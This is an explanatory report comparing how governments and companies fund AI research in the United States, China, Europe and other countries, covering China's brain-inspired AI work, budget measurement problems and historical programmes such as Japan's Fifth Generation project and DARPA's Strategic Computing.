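# State and corporate funding of AI research across countries, China's brain-inspired AI programmes, and the race to advanced AI

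## How states and companies pay for AI research, and what brain-inspired AI is

Governments and companies both pay for research in artificial intelligence (AI), and the mix differs from country to country. In the United States, companies supply most of the money. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 budget year and private AI investment at over $109 billion in 2024, though the private figure covers more than research. In China, private firms also do much of the leading work, alongside state plans, state investment funds and long programmes that combine AI with the study of the brain. Some Chinese scientists think these brain programmes may one day produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual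 work people can do. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) documented that hope and found no sign that a breakthrough was close.

### The channels of state money

A state-directed programme is research for which a government sets the goals, budget and schedule, regardless of who does the work. Governments also fund a lot of AI research on looser terms.

Competitive grants give researchers a good deal of freedom because researchers propose the projects and an agency chooses among them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub, with the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel as partners. Its main Chinese counterpart is the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC).

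In a mission programme, the government chooses the problem first. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes a Chinese scheme called "challenge-based leadership", in which officials publish a list of bottleneck technologies and teams agree to deadlines before they receive flexible funding. The China Brain Project, which runs from 2016 to 2030, is a much larger mission programme.

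A government can also set up its own laboratories. *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of Chinese AI policy by the US research organisation RAND, lists Shanghai AI Lab and Zhejiang Lab among China's public research bodies.

Government procurement gives firms sales revenue rather than research funding. Rules that China's State Council issued in September 2025 give domestic goods a 20% price advantage in bids for government contracts, so a domestic bid of ¥100 is treated as if it were ¥80. Purchasing rules can also keep costs out of public budgets. DiPippo and colleagues point out that when Beijing presses state-owned firms to try new domestic equipment, those firms bear part of the risk, which doesn't appear in any science budget.

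Subsidised computing has become more important because training a large model takes many specialised chips. Chinese local governments issue "compute vouchers", typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, which companies exchange for time in a data centre, according to *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), a Foreign Policy Research Institute analysis. The nearest American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, serves researchers and students more than start-ups. The National Science Foundation says the resource's pilot has supported over 800 projects since 2024.

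The Chinese state seeds government guidance funds with public money, and the funds buy stakes in firms in sectors the state has chosen. The United States has nothing of comparable size. CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, describes them as public-private funds with both financial and policy aims. The public share comes from taxes, land sales and contributions by state-owned firms and banks, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from Stanford. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) announced the launch of one such fund in December 2025. Its central company puts money into three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capitalists. Only the smaller funds choose firms, within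 the sectors Beijing has picked.

Tax relief leaves the choice of research project entirely to the firm. Since 2023, all qualifying Chinese firms have been able to deduct 200% of their research costs from their taxable profit. A firm that spends ¥100 on research and pays the standard 25% tax rate deducts ¥200 and saves ¥50 in tax, so its net cost is ¥50. It needs about ¥67 of pre-tax profit to cover that cost (50 ÷ 0.75), compared with ¥100 under an ordinary 100% deduction. The ¥33 difference is the implied subsidy, about a third of the spending. This is close to the official OECD figure of just over 32% cited by DiPippo and colleagues. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, is 15%, and the US figure is 3%. The calculation assumes that the firm is profitable, since a start-up with no taxable profit gets little immediate help from a deduction.

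### How companies pay

Companies fund AI research with revenue from customers and money from investors. The biggest ones put much of this into capital spending, which means buying assets that last for years, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion. This total is a poor measure of research spending, because the same data centre trains new models and serves paying customers, but capital spending does limit how large an experiment a company can run.

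Even very large revenues may not cover spending on this scale. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell within a year from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. A company in that position has to use savings, borrow or find new investors.

Young firms without much revenue rely on venture capital investors, who buy a stake early and hope to sell it later for more. The terms vary widely. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised over $7.4 billion in its first outside round, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Reuters could not independently verify the details, but it reported that most investors had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, keep their money there for five years and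 give up voting rights.

### Who sets the goal, and who can stop the work

An agency or ministry sets the goal of a public programme, while a company's founder or board sets its research goals within the limits of what customers and investors will pay for. CSIS infers that public money pays for early ideas and shared tools while private money pays for late-stage research and products, and that each makes the other more productive. The economic argument is that a firm captures only part of the benefit of its research, so it spends less on research than would be best for society. CSIS's examples of such underfunded research are privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output). CSIS was arguing for larger federal budgets, and its scheme fits some companies badly. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI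 rivalry*, reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was pursuing AGI, which is not late-stage product work.

Both states and companies can be impatient funders of AI research. Shareholders judge listed companies every quarter, and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its results for the third quarter of 2026, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chinese state funding can be just as short-term by the time it reaches a firm. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang describes how guidance funds with nominal horizons of 15 to 20 years come to demand returns in three to five. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want visible results before they leave, and private fund managers add clauses that require a firm to buy back the investor's stake, with interest,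 if it misses a target. Wang relies partly on anonymous interviews. DiPippo and colleagues put the typical fund life at six or seven years rather than 15 to 20, but they also judge it far too short for the technologies concerned. If the reported terms are right, DeepSeek's private backers committed their money for longer than many state-backed start-ups can count on.

Disclosure varies as much within the United States and China as between them. Large listed American companies report capital spending every quarter but don't separate out AI research. NSF names each institute it funds and the university that leads it. China does not publish a detailed budget by economic function, so researchers collect subsidy figures from the accounts of listed firms, which produce only about 9% of the country's value added. Unlisted firms in both countries disclose the least.

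It is harder to tell who can stop the work. A legislature or ministry can end a public programme by ending its budget. Shareholders can press a board to change course, unless the founder holds the votes. The Chinese state can also use a "golden share", a stake of 1–2% with special rights that can include a board seat and a veto. State bodies hold such stakes in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, among others. The state gained weaker rights in DeepSeek's first funding round, where the state-run National AI Industry Investment Fund was reportedly the only investor to invest directly in the company, keep its vote and accept no lock-up. A vote gives the fund much less power than a veto would, and the reported terms don't establish that it could halt a project. State-backed institutions also joined private investors in a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's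 $16 Billion Funding*.

### What brain-inspired AI is

Loosely speaking, all modern AI is brain-inspired, since artificial neural networks are modelled on nerve cells, with connected units and adjustable connection strengths. Hannas and colleagues call a system "weakly" brain-inspired if it matches some human skill, such as reasoning about causes, by whatever method works. "Strong" brain-inspired AI requires a mathematical description of what nerve cells do, which a computer then runs to reproduce the behaviour. Chinese scientists pursue this alongside two related fields, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces.

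- **Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips.** In a spiking neural network each unit sends a brief pulse only when its input passes a threshold, as a nerve cell does. A neuromorphic chip is hardware for such networks, with memory and computation placed together. The attraction is economy: a human brain runs on about 25 watts.
- **Connectomics**, the mapping of connections between nerve cells. By 2020 researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a roundworm and some 25,000 in a fly. A human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also limits what a brain can compute without determining it, so even a complete map would not be a working model.
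- **Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs)**, devices that read signals from the brain, or send signals to it, and link it to a computer. Electrodes inside the skull give clearer signals than electrodes on the scalp, at the price of surgery, infection risk and scarring. AI helps to decode the signals. A BCI does not in itself make an AI system more capable.
- **Models of human cognition**, which aim at abilities such as attention, planning, memory for particular events, and learning a new task without losing an old one. Ordinary networks are prone to that last failure, known as catastrophic forgetting.

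Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are brain-inspired only in the loose sense. They learn by predicting the next piece of text across huge amounts of writing, and their units pass numbers from layer to layer with no equivalent of the timing of a pulse. Hannas and colleagues quote an estimate that a brain cell gets 5–10% of its input from the preceding layer, whereas a unit in an artificial network gets almost all of its input from there. Advocates of the strong approach hope for machines that learn from a single example and use little power. Their complaints about how much data and electricity conventional AI needs remain more valid than their former complaint that it could do only one task at a time. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about medicine.

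### AGI and the three races

There is no agreed test for AGI, so two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. Hannas and colleagues describe AGI as "human-equivalent", which is a higher bar than being able to do "most of the intellectual work that people can do". In older literature, AGI is also called "strong AI", which is easy to confuse with strong brain-inspired AI. The terms mean different things, although some researchers think AGI will require brain-inspired AI.

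"Race" is an even looser term. It can mean a race to AGI, which has an endpoint, though a poorly defined one, and where arriving first might matter a great deal. It can also mean a race to put AI to economic use, which has no endpoint and in which several countries can gain at once. Or it can mean a race for military advantage, where what matters is the gap between rivals, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A country can lead in one race and trail in another, and a policy that makes sense in the economic race may be reckless in the race to AGI.

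Analysts disagree about whether China is racing mainly to apply AI or also to build AGI. RAND contrasts Washington, where people sometimes speak of a "race to AGI", with Beijing, where leaders talk about economic and industrial applications and also want military capability. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group that follows China, rejects the view that Beijing's policy is pragmatic and puts applications first. It argues that Beijing wants both wide use of AI, which gives the Party commercial value and political legitimacy, and frontier research, which keeps open the path to AGI. Much of the evidence fits either view. For example, a state computing centre's construction budget would look the same whether the centre ran factory software or trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time).

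### Why the evidence can disagree

That dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. Policy documents record what officials want others to believe or do, and budgets miss any support that doesn't pass through them. Estimates of total spending also differ. DiPippo and colleagues compare a study that put China's industrial policy spending at 1.7% of GDP or more in 2019 with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study that put it at about 4% in 2023. Most of the gap comes from method, because the IMF study used a broader measure of the value of cheap land and credit and assumed that unlisted firms receive support at the same rate as listed ones.

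Other kinds of evidence are useful for different questions, and each has limits. A laboratory result shows that a chip or model did a particular task under particular conditions, but it may never be used outside the laboratory. Statistical studies average over firms that received money years ago, when the technology was different. The reliability of a formal model of a race depends on its assumptions about what the racers want. Case histories are detailed but few. Audits test finished systems without revealing who wanted them to behave as they do, and a signed agreement doesn't prove that the parties comply with it.

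Whether guidance funds count as a success also depends on the goal they are judged against. Wang considers them largely inefficient at earning returns but, so far, remarkably effective at building an industry.

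## Budget records: what governments and companies spend

Government spending on artificial intelligence is spread across health grants, defence contracts, university budgets and industrial funds, so anyone who wants a national total has to assemble it from records kept for other purposes. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), a summary of a Stanford workshop, lists the definition of AI first among the field's measurement problems, because every count of public and private investment depends on it. Analysts still use different definitions, and the choice can determine whether the United States or China appears to spend more public money on AI.

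### How analysts count public money

Many counts of AI spending come from searching a database of government contracts and grants for terms such as "machine learning" or "computer vision" and adding up the awards that contain them. The result depends on how applicants write. The search misses AI projects that use none of the terms, and it includes the full value of a project that mentions neural networks once in its abstract. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET study, Acharya and Arnold (2019) ran such a search on Chinese research grants, read the largest results by hand, and found that several had no meaningful connection with AI.

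Budget lines are a tidier source, but they can understate AI spending. In the United States, a federal programme called NITRD (Networking and Information Technology Research and Development) sorts agencies' computing research into categories. A project goes in the AI category only if it doesn't mainly belong in another one, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), reports $654.4 million in the AI category for the 2020 budget year and another $319.1 million of AI work in the other categories. The AI line alone therefore leaves out about a third of the money. The method also works only where a government publishes such lines, and China's finance ministry doesn't publish one for AI.

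The largest spending figures come from announced funds, and comparisons based on them are the least reliable. In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI industry fund, which commentators compared with past US government spending on AI research. Colvin and colleagues objected that the Tianjin figure did not appear to be an annual sum, to be limited to research, to come from the central government, or to represent any actual payment.

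The stage a sum has reached therefore matters. Announced money is what a government or fund hopes to raise or spend, including American budget requests, which Congress can change. Committed money has a contract, a grant award or subscribed capital behind it. Spent money has been paid out, and for AI it is the hardest of the three to observe.

### The American and European records

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, counts about $20.4 billion of US public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024. Grants make up $15.9 billion, contracts $3.9 billion, and Other Transaction Agreements, which are flexible deals outside the ordinary procurement rules, about $650 million. These amounts are obligations, or legally binding promises to pay, so they only approximate actual spending. Stanford HAI counts an award's obligations only from the point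 when AI first appears in it, to avoid counting older work as AI. Spending rose quickly towards the end of the period, reaching about $5.9 billion in 2024.

The Department of Defense accounts for 73% of the value of contracts and flexible agreements over the whole period, but very little of the grants. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services made 42% of AI grants by value and the National Science Foundation 38%. Applied to that year's totals, these shares make the health department the largest public funder of AI in the United States, with about $2.1 billion, compared with about $1.9 billion for the science foundation and $0.7 billion for defence.

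That result probably depends heavily on the method. Federal Budget IQ, a firm that analyses US budgets, put the planned AI investment of the National Institutes of Health, the health department's main research agency, at $1.12 billion for the 2025 budget year. It put the National Science Foundation's core AI funding at $494 million. Part of the gap comes from the different years, awards that run for several years, and AI work filed outside the core category. But a search of award records can also pick up a cancer study that uses machine learning to read scans, which a budget officer may reasonably file under cancer.

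The CSIS figure of roughly $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 (the budget year that ended in September 2025) matches a total of $3,316.1 million published by NITRD. NITRD describes that total as the investment its agencies requested, so it is a plan rather than a record of spending. The "non-defence" label is also doubtful, because the agencies on NITRD's list include the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force. Federal Budget IQ lists $314 million of core AI funding for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and $233 million for the rest of the Department of Defense. Subtracting both leaves about $2.8 billion, the same figure that Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, gives for federal AI research outside the Pentagon in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

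Both figures are far below what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended in 2021. It wanted non-defence funding to double every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The lower and better-defined figure is a little over a sixth of the 2025 target.

Later budget requests don't move towards the target either, though they cover much more than AI. GovCIO Media's *President’s FY2026 Budget Request Puts Big Bets on Tech* reported that the White House's request for fiscal 2026 proposed to cut non-defence discretionary spending by 22.6% while keeping money for AI and quantum research at key agencies. For fiscal 2027, the president asked for 4% less for non-defence research and nearly 80% more for defence research, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank that argues for larger research budgets. Most of the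 defence increase would go to development and late-stage testing, while the Pentagon's basic research would be cut by 9% and its applied research by 15%. The kind of early work that universities do could therefore get less money despite the overall rise in military research spending.

For Europe, Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts over the same 12 years, including $1.6 billion for Britain, $505 million for Germany and $320 million for France. These totals are commitments and probably exceed actual spending. Many European contracts are framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for several years of purchases, and the published value is typically the maximum. The totals exclude European grants because no systematic data on them exist.

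This makes comparing the American $20.4 billion with the European $3.7 billion close to meaningless. Excluding grants from the American total as well leaves about $4.6 billion in contracts and flexible agreements, against Europe's $3.7 billion. In 2024 Europe was ahead, with roughly $1.25 billion against $0.81 billion. The European figures are ceilings, so Europe may not have bought more AI than the US government did, but most of the apparent fivefold American lead comes from counting grants on one side only. Contracts are also a poor guide to research, because general government bodies placed 63% of the European total by value in 2024, and much of what an administration buys is probably software and services for its own use.

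China is not in these spending tables, but it is in Stanford HAI's count of AI supercomputers that states own alone or share with companies, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. By 2025 the cumulative totals were 85 in China (about 40% of the count), 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America, 27 in the rest of East Asia and the Pacific, 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa, and 2 in South Asia. The count gives small and large machines equal weight, and private owners hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity, so the ranking is a better guide to how often states build supercomputers than to how much computing they control.

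### Estimates for China

Acharya and Arnold tried to estimate China's public spending on AI research in 2018. They began with the finance ministry's figures for all government research: 64.9 billion yuan on basic research and 371.8 billion yuan on applied research and development. They then needed to work out AI's share of each.

Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share of basic research funding from the grants of NSFC, China's natural science foundation. Their keyword search put AI at 3.1% of grant money, while the foundation's own statistics put it at 1.2% of its main grant programme, or 3.2% with automation included. They settled on a range of 1–3%. For applied research, they sorted the 594 sub-projects in 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programmes, which fund work on practical problems. They counted 22 sub-projects as AI under a strict definition and 85 under a loose one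 that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. The calls gave no budget for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that sub-projects in the same programme received equal amounts, and arrived at 3–10%. Multiplying these shares by the ministry's totals gives $1.7–5.7 billion for civilian AI research.

The military part of the estimate is much weaker. The ministry did not state a purpose for 308.8 billion yuan of science spending. To get an upper bound, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, that 60% of it went to research, and that AI received about the same share as in civilian science. This adds at most $2.7 billion. They estimate a total of $2.0–8.4 billion for 2018, with "very low certainty", and ask readers to take from it only an order of magnitude, which is a few billion dollars and at most closer to ten.

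That was still enough to refute a popular claim about China's AI spending. In 2018, a US Air Force general said that China's total spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the money was public or for research, but commentators then compared the figure with the Pentagon's AI research budget.

A later CSET study of more than 18,300 public contracts from the Chinese armed forces concluded that they could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more, according to the South China Morning Post. However, equipment contracts are not research budgets, and secrecy makes estimates of both militaries' spending uncertain.

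Colvin and colleagues asked a narrower question than Acharya and Arnold, estimating only the Chinese spending that can fairly be compared with the official US figure. They applied the American budget definition of AI to Chinese projects and found $138 million for 2018. NSFC supplied $32 million of this, the National Key R&D Programmes $24 million, and state "megaprojects" $82 million. They called the total a lower bound. It leaves out projects in neighbouring fields such as robotics, even those that include some AI.

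Most of the gap between the estimates of $138 million and several billion dollars comes from extrapolation. Colvin and colleagues added up the projects they could identify, while Acharya and Arnold applied the AI shares from a sample to the whole research budget. Colvin and colleagues thought it unsafe to extrapolate this way. The two programmes with usable data made up only about 10% of China's $60 billion of non-defence research spending, and both teams had looked where they already knew they would find AI.

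Different definitions of AI explain the rest of the gap. For the key programmes alone, Colvin and colleagues examined about 50% more money than Acharya and Arnold but classed less of it as AI spending, $24 million against $62–267 million. Acharya and Arnold had counted self-described AI projects. Together, the two studies provide better support for an upper limit on 2018 spending than for any central estimate.

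Newer estimates are no more certain. Recorded Future judged in May 2025, with low confidence, that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI-related research, roughly as much as the $2.8 billion in US federal spending on such research outside the Pentagon. It thought US federal spending was probably somewhat higher. Its evidence, drawn from NSFC's information science department, three institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a national AI megaproject, suggested that spending fell until about 2023, perhaps because of the pandemic.

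The ranking reverses once local government and guidance funds are included. These funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to research published by the National Bureau of Economic Research and cited by Recorded Future. Spread over 2013–23, when most of the deals took place, that is about $16.7 billion a year, far more than any American state programme. However, the research uses a very broad definition of an AI firm, and the funds mix private and public money. The funds also buy stakes in companies rather than award research grants, so a firm may spend the money on a factory, and the fund may later sell its shares at a profit. Statistical studies of the firms are needed to tell whether such investment changes what they do.

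Guidance funds can also spend far less than they announce. Acharya and Arnold listed 48 funds that plausibly covered AI in 2018, with combined targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, which would leave these 48 with about $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, an unusually fast pace, they would invest about $40 billion a year. Most of the funds also covered many other industries. Using a generous assumption about AI's share, Acharya and Arnold estimated that the funds invested $2–8 billion in AI that year, around 1% of the combined target. They expected that only a fraction of this paid for research.

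In January 2025, two state-backed investment companies set up China's National AI Industry Investment Fund with registered capital of 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). The money is committed, but the fund can invest it over several years, so it isn't comparable to an annual budget. The same month, Bank of China announced at least 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) of financial support for the AI industry over five years. This support probably includes loans, which borrowers have to repay.

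In March 2025 the government announced a national venture capital guidance fund, launched that December, which would also try to raise 1 trillion yuan. The fund is to run for 20 years and covers quantum science and future energy as well as AI. If it raised the full amount and invested it evenly, it would invest 50 billion yuan a year, or about $7 billion, across all its fields. Adding the two trillion-yuan plans together would not give a meaningful total for Chinese AI spending, because one is bank finance over five years and the other is fund capital over 20 years.

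China's central budget for 2026 is firmer but much less specific evidence. It sets aside 426.42 billion yuan ($62 billion) for science and technology, 10% more than in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026). Funding for basic research rises by 16.3% to 116.9 billion yuan, while funding for applied research falls by 13.3% to 156.9 billion. Multiplying these amounts by the AI shares from 2018, which are eight years old, would probably underestimate AI spending.

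### Other governments

Budget records for most other countries are even thinner. Stanford HAI's spending count covers only the United States and Europe, so the table has no AI total for the Asian and Gulf governments. For these governments, it lists other signs of state effort, which are not substitutes for a budget. The defence research budgets come from the OECD and cover all subjects, not just AI. The OECD's figures on total research spending follow.

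| Government | Public AI contracts, 2013–24 | Stage | Other signs of state effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | About $2.1 billion (Europe without the UK, so a few non-members are in it) | Committed | Defence research budgets up 11.5% in 2024 (budgeted) |
| UK | $1.6 billion, of which $454 million in 2024 | Committed | Partnership with OpenAI on data centres (announced) |
| France | $320 million, also part of the EU row | Committed | – |
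| Japan | No comparable total | – | Defence research budget up 17.9% in 2024 (budgeted) |
| South Korea | No comparable total | – | Partnership with OpenAI on data centres (announced) |
| India | No comparable total | – | Partnership with OpenAI on data centres (announced); 2 state-backed AI supercomputers in all South Asia (built) |
| Gulf states | No comparable total | – | United Arab Emirates' partnership with OpenAI on data centres (announced); 3 state-backed AI supercomputers in the whole Middle East and North Africa (built) |

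The partnerships are part of OpenAI's Stargate project. Nvidia runs a similar scheme, usually with a domestic telecoms company, to help build what governments then present as national AI infrastructure. Public and private money are hard to separate in such projects, even when the contracts are known. A government may contribute land, electricity or a promise to buy computing time, and a count of contracts and grants would include only some of that.

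### Total research spending and the choice of currency

Statistics on total research spending are better than those on AI because national agencies have collected them for decades under shared definitions. They don't measure AI spending directly, but they show how much the choice of currency conversion matters. In March 2026 the OECD reported that China had slightly passed the United States in total research spending in 2024, at about $1 trillion each. ITIF gives the same data as $1.03 trillion for China and $1.01 trillion for the United States.

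Both organisations convert yuan into dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that reflects what money buys in each country. Whether China appears ahead of the United States or behind it depends on the conversion rate. China spent about 3.6 trillion yuan on research in 2024. At the latest PPP estimate of 3.5 yuan to the dollar, that is $1.03 trillion, or 102% of the American figure. The OECD uses the PPP rate from 2020, 4 yuan to the dollar, and puts China at 90–95% of the United States. At market exchange rates, China's spending is about 50% of the American figure, up from 44% in 2014 and 8% in 2004.

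Press reports often mix the conventions. UA.News' *China increases research spending to 3.9 trillion yuan*, which relays South China Morning Post reporting, converts China's 2025 total to $583 billion at the exchange rate and therefore ranks China second to the United States.

The OECD generally prefers purchasing power parity (PPP) for international comparisons, but it warns that the available rates were made for whole economies, not research, and that revisions can be large. For AI, the choice between PPP and market exchange rates depends on what the money buys. A laboratory in Beijing pays its staff local wages, so PPP is a fair way to convert its salary bill. Advanced chips trade internationally at dollar prices, so a yuan buys no more of them than the market exchange rate allows. American export controls can make the best chips even more expensive in China, or unobtainable. PPP therefore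 becomes less suitable for comparing AI budgets as they shift from salaries to computing.

Acharya and Arnold converted yuan to dollars at the exchange rate of 6.9. If 4 yuan bought as much research as a dollar, their range for 2018 would rise from $2.0–8.4 billion to about $3.4–14.4 billion. This correction is large but smaller than their uncertainty over what share of Chinese research was about AI.

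Companies accounted for more than 77% of Chinese research spending in 2025, according to UA.News, compared with 73% in 2024 across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. The Chinese figure includes state-owned companies, however. Colvin and colleagues considered counting part of those companies' research as government spending, but they saw no way to tell which projects a firm had chosen and which the government had pressed it to take on, so they classed all of it as business spending. That is a sensible accounting rule, but it makes China's high business share weak evidence that the state has reduced its role.

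Public research budgets are falling in many rich countries. The OECD found a drop of 4.1% after inflation across its members in 2024. The combined budgets of the nine members that had reported for 2025 by March 2026 fell by over 5%, and the American budget fell by 7.9%. China, by contrast, plans a 10% rise for 2026, though that figure isn't adjusted for inflation and covers only the central government, so it isn't exactly comparable.

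### Private investment and capital spending

Private investment in AI has grown so fast that the choice of year can change a comparison as much as the choice of definition. Stanford HAI counted about $5.9 billion in US public spending on AI in 2024. Private investment that year was about $109 billion, or 19 times as much. In 2025 it was $285.9 billion, or 49 times the 2024 public figure.

Other published figures widen the range. Stanford HAI compares the $285.9 billion for 2025 with all 12 years of public spending, which gives a ratio of 14. Dividing instead by the $3.3 billion budget request for fiscal 2025 gives about 86. The ratio of 19 is the soundest, because both of its sums are recorded amounts for the same year. The ratio of 86 also compares roughly the same year, but one of its sums is only a request. Even the ratio of 19 compares research grants and government purchases with money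 that investors put into companies, which spend it on sales staff and offices as well as research.

It is also unclear which companies to count. One participant at the workshop that Mishra and colleagues summarised asked whether an AI company is one that makes AI tools, one that uses them, or both. The answer changes the sample for China several times over. A Georgetown University data project behind some of the private investment figures tracks 2,100 Chinese AI companies, while the study of guidance funds found over 9,000. Recorded Future adds that the private figures for China probably include money from guidance funds, so adding state investment to them is likely to count some of it twice. Recorded Future still finds American private investment far ahead of Chinese private investment, and the gap is too wide for double counting to explain.

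Capital spending is larger still. Fitzgerald put the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, more than twice the roughly $320 billion that Recorded Future had cited as a projection for American AI capital spending in 2025. Hardly any of this would count as research under the official American definitions set out by Colvin and colleagues, which cover systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications of it. The National Science Foundation's survey of companies excludes buildings that a firm does not use solely for a research project, such as data centres that also serve customers. It also excludes work to adapt an existing product to a customer's requirements.

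Capital spending also leaves out some research costs. It excludes most researchers' salaries and the rent that developers pay cloud companies for computing, which they record as a running cost. It is still a fair guide to capacity, where American firms have a large lead, but that lead is in equipment they could use for research, not in research itself.

*China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (Korea Times, 2026) reports an attempt at a broader measure by researchers affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. Capital spending by big technology firms in China will be about an eighth of that in the United States in 2026. The researchers estimate total AI spending at $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States, or about one to four. The Chinese total consists of $160 billion of capital spending by all kinds of companies and $60 billion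 for training and running models.

The team is right that the big-firm measure misses state telecoms operators, local computing centres and smaller companies, which are likely to matter more in China than in the United States. But the broader total may count some activity twice. If a start-up pays a cloud company for computing time, and the cloud company has bought chips to provide it, the total could include both the chips, as capital spending, and the start-up's payment, as a cost of running models. The Korea Times breaks down only China's total, so its readers can't tell whether the $840 billion for the United States includes the same running costs. The study also appeared a month after *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called for more public confidence in China's AI. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the team also reported a result less flattering to Beijing.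 It expects AI investment to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American economic growth in 2026 and less than 0.4 points to China's.

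## Case histories: state AI programmes from the Fifth Generation to the Genesis Mission

Budget records show how much governments promise and spend on AI, but not what comes of the money. That can be judged only from completed programmes, and the best-documented ones date from the 1980s. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a plan for computers that would understand speech, reason as people do and explain their conclusions. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had their own programmes, and about 20 national programmes eventually followed.

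### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Engineers had defined earlier generations of computers by their components, from valves to transistors to integrated circuits, but MITI defined the fifth by what it would be able to do. Its planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer gives the machine facts and rules and the machine derives what follows from them. For example, given a list of everyone's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can name all the grandparents. Because long chains of deduction are slow, the planned prototype would have 1,000 processors working in parallel.

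Western governments took the plan seriously because of MITI's record. Between 1976 and 1980 the ministry organised a joint project on very dense memory and logic chips, which cost 72 billion yen, 30 billion of it public. The project left Japanese firms leading the world in making these chips. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, argues that foreigners misread this success. The firms had done most of the work in their own groups, on products they already meant to sell, and fewer than 20% of the resulting patents belonged to more than one company. American companies had also shown them where the technology was heading. The Fifth Generation project had neither advantage, since no one had built such a machine or was waiting to buy one.

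MITI set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, known as ICOT. The ministry had expected eight electronics companies to match its funding, but they only lent researchers, and the government paid for them. By the end of the original ten years, the state had spent about 54 billion yen. A New York Times report of June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, put the amount at $400 million.

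The project met its early targets and then fell behind. When ICOT showed its results in 1992, its three largest machines had 256 processors each. NEC, one of the eight companies, displayed its equipment without the company logo. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, and extended the project to finish the remaining work.

Much of the trouble came from the plan itself. Ray cites a *Nature* article which argued that by the mid-1980s other approaches, including neural networks, looked more promising. But MITI had secured its budget by promising the finance ministry a 1,000-processor machine, which made it hard to change course, so it carried on. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, replied that parallel processing would be central to future computing. He was right about parallelism, but the highly parallel chips behind today's AI run neural networks rather than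 logic programs.

Some of the project's defenders think its critics judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintain that its purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. Giving away the software is consistent with that account, but MITI's hope that companies would match its funding is less so, and the missing processors were a technical shortfall whatever the purpose. The project's most lasting result was probably the experience gained by the 184 researchers, all under 35, who worked at ICOT in its first ten years, though Ray found it hard to say when that experience would bring benefits.

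### Strategic Computing in the United States

The Pentagon's DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in the hope of achieving machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a long disagreement over what the money was for. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology. He expected better chips to lead to faster machines, which would run AI software with uses that nobody could yet specify. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to get the programme through Congress and wanted military uses and dated milestones from the start.

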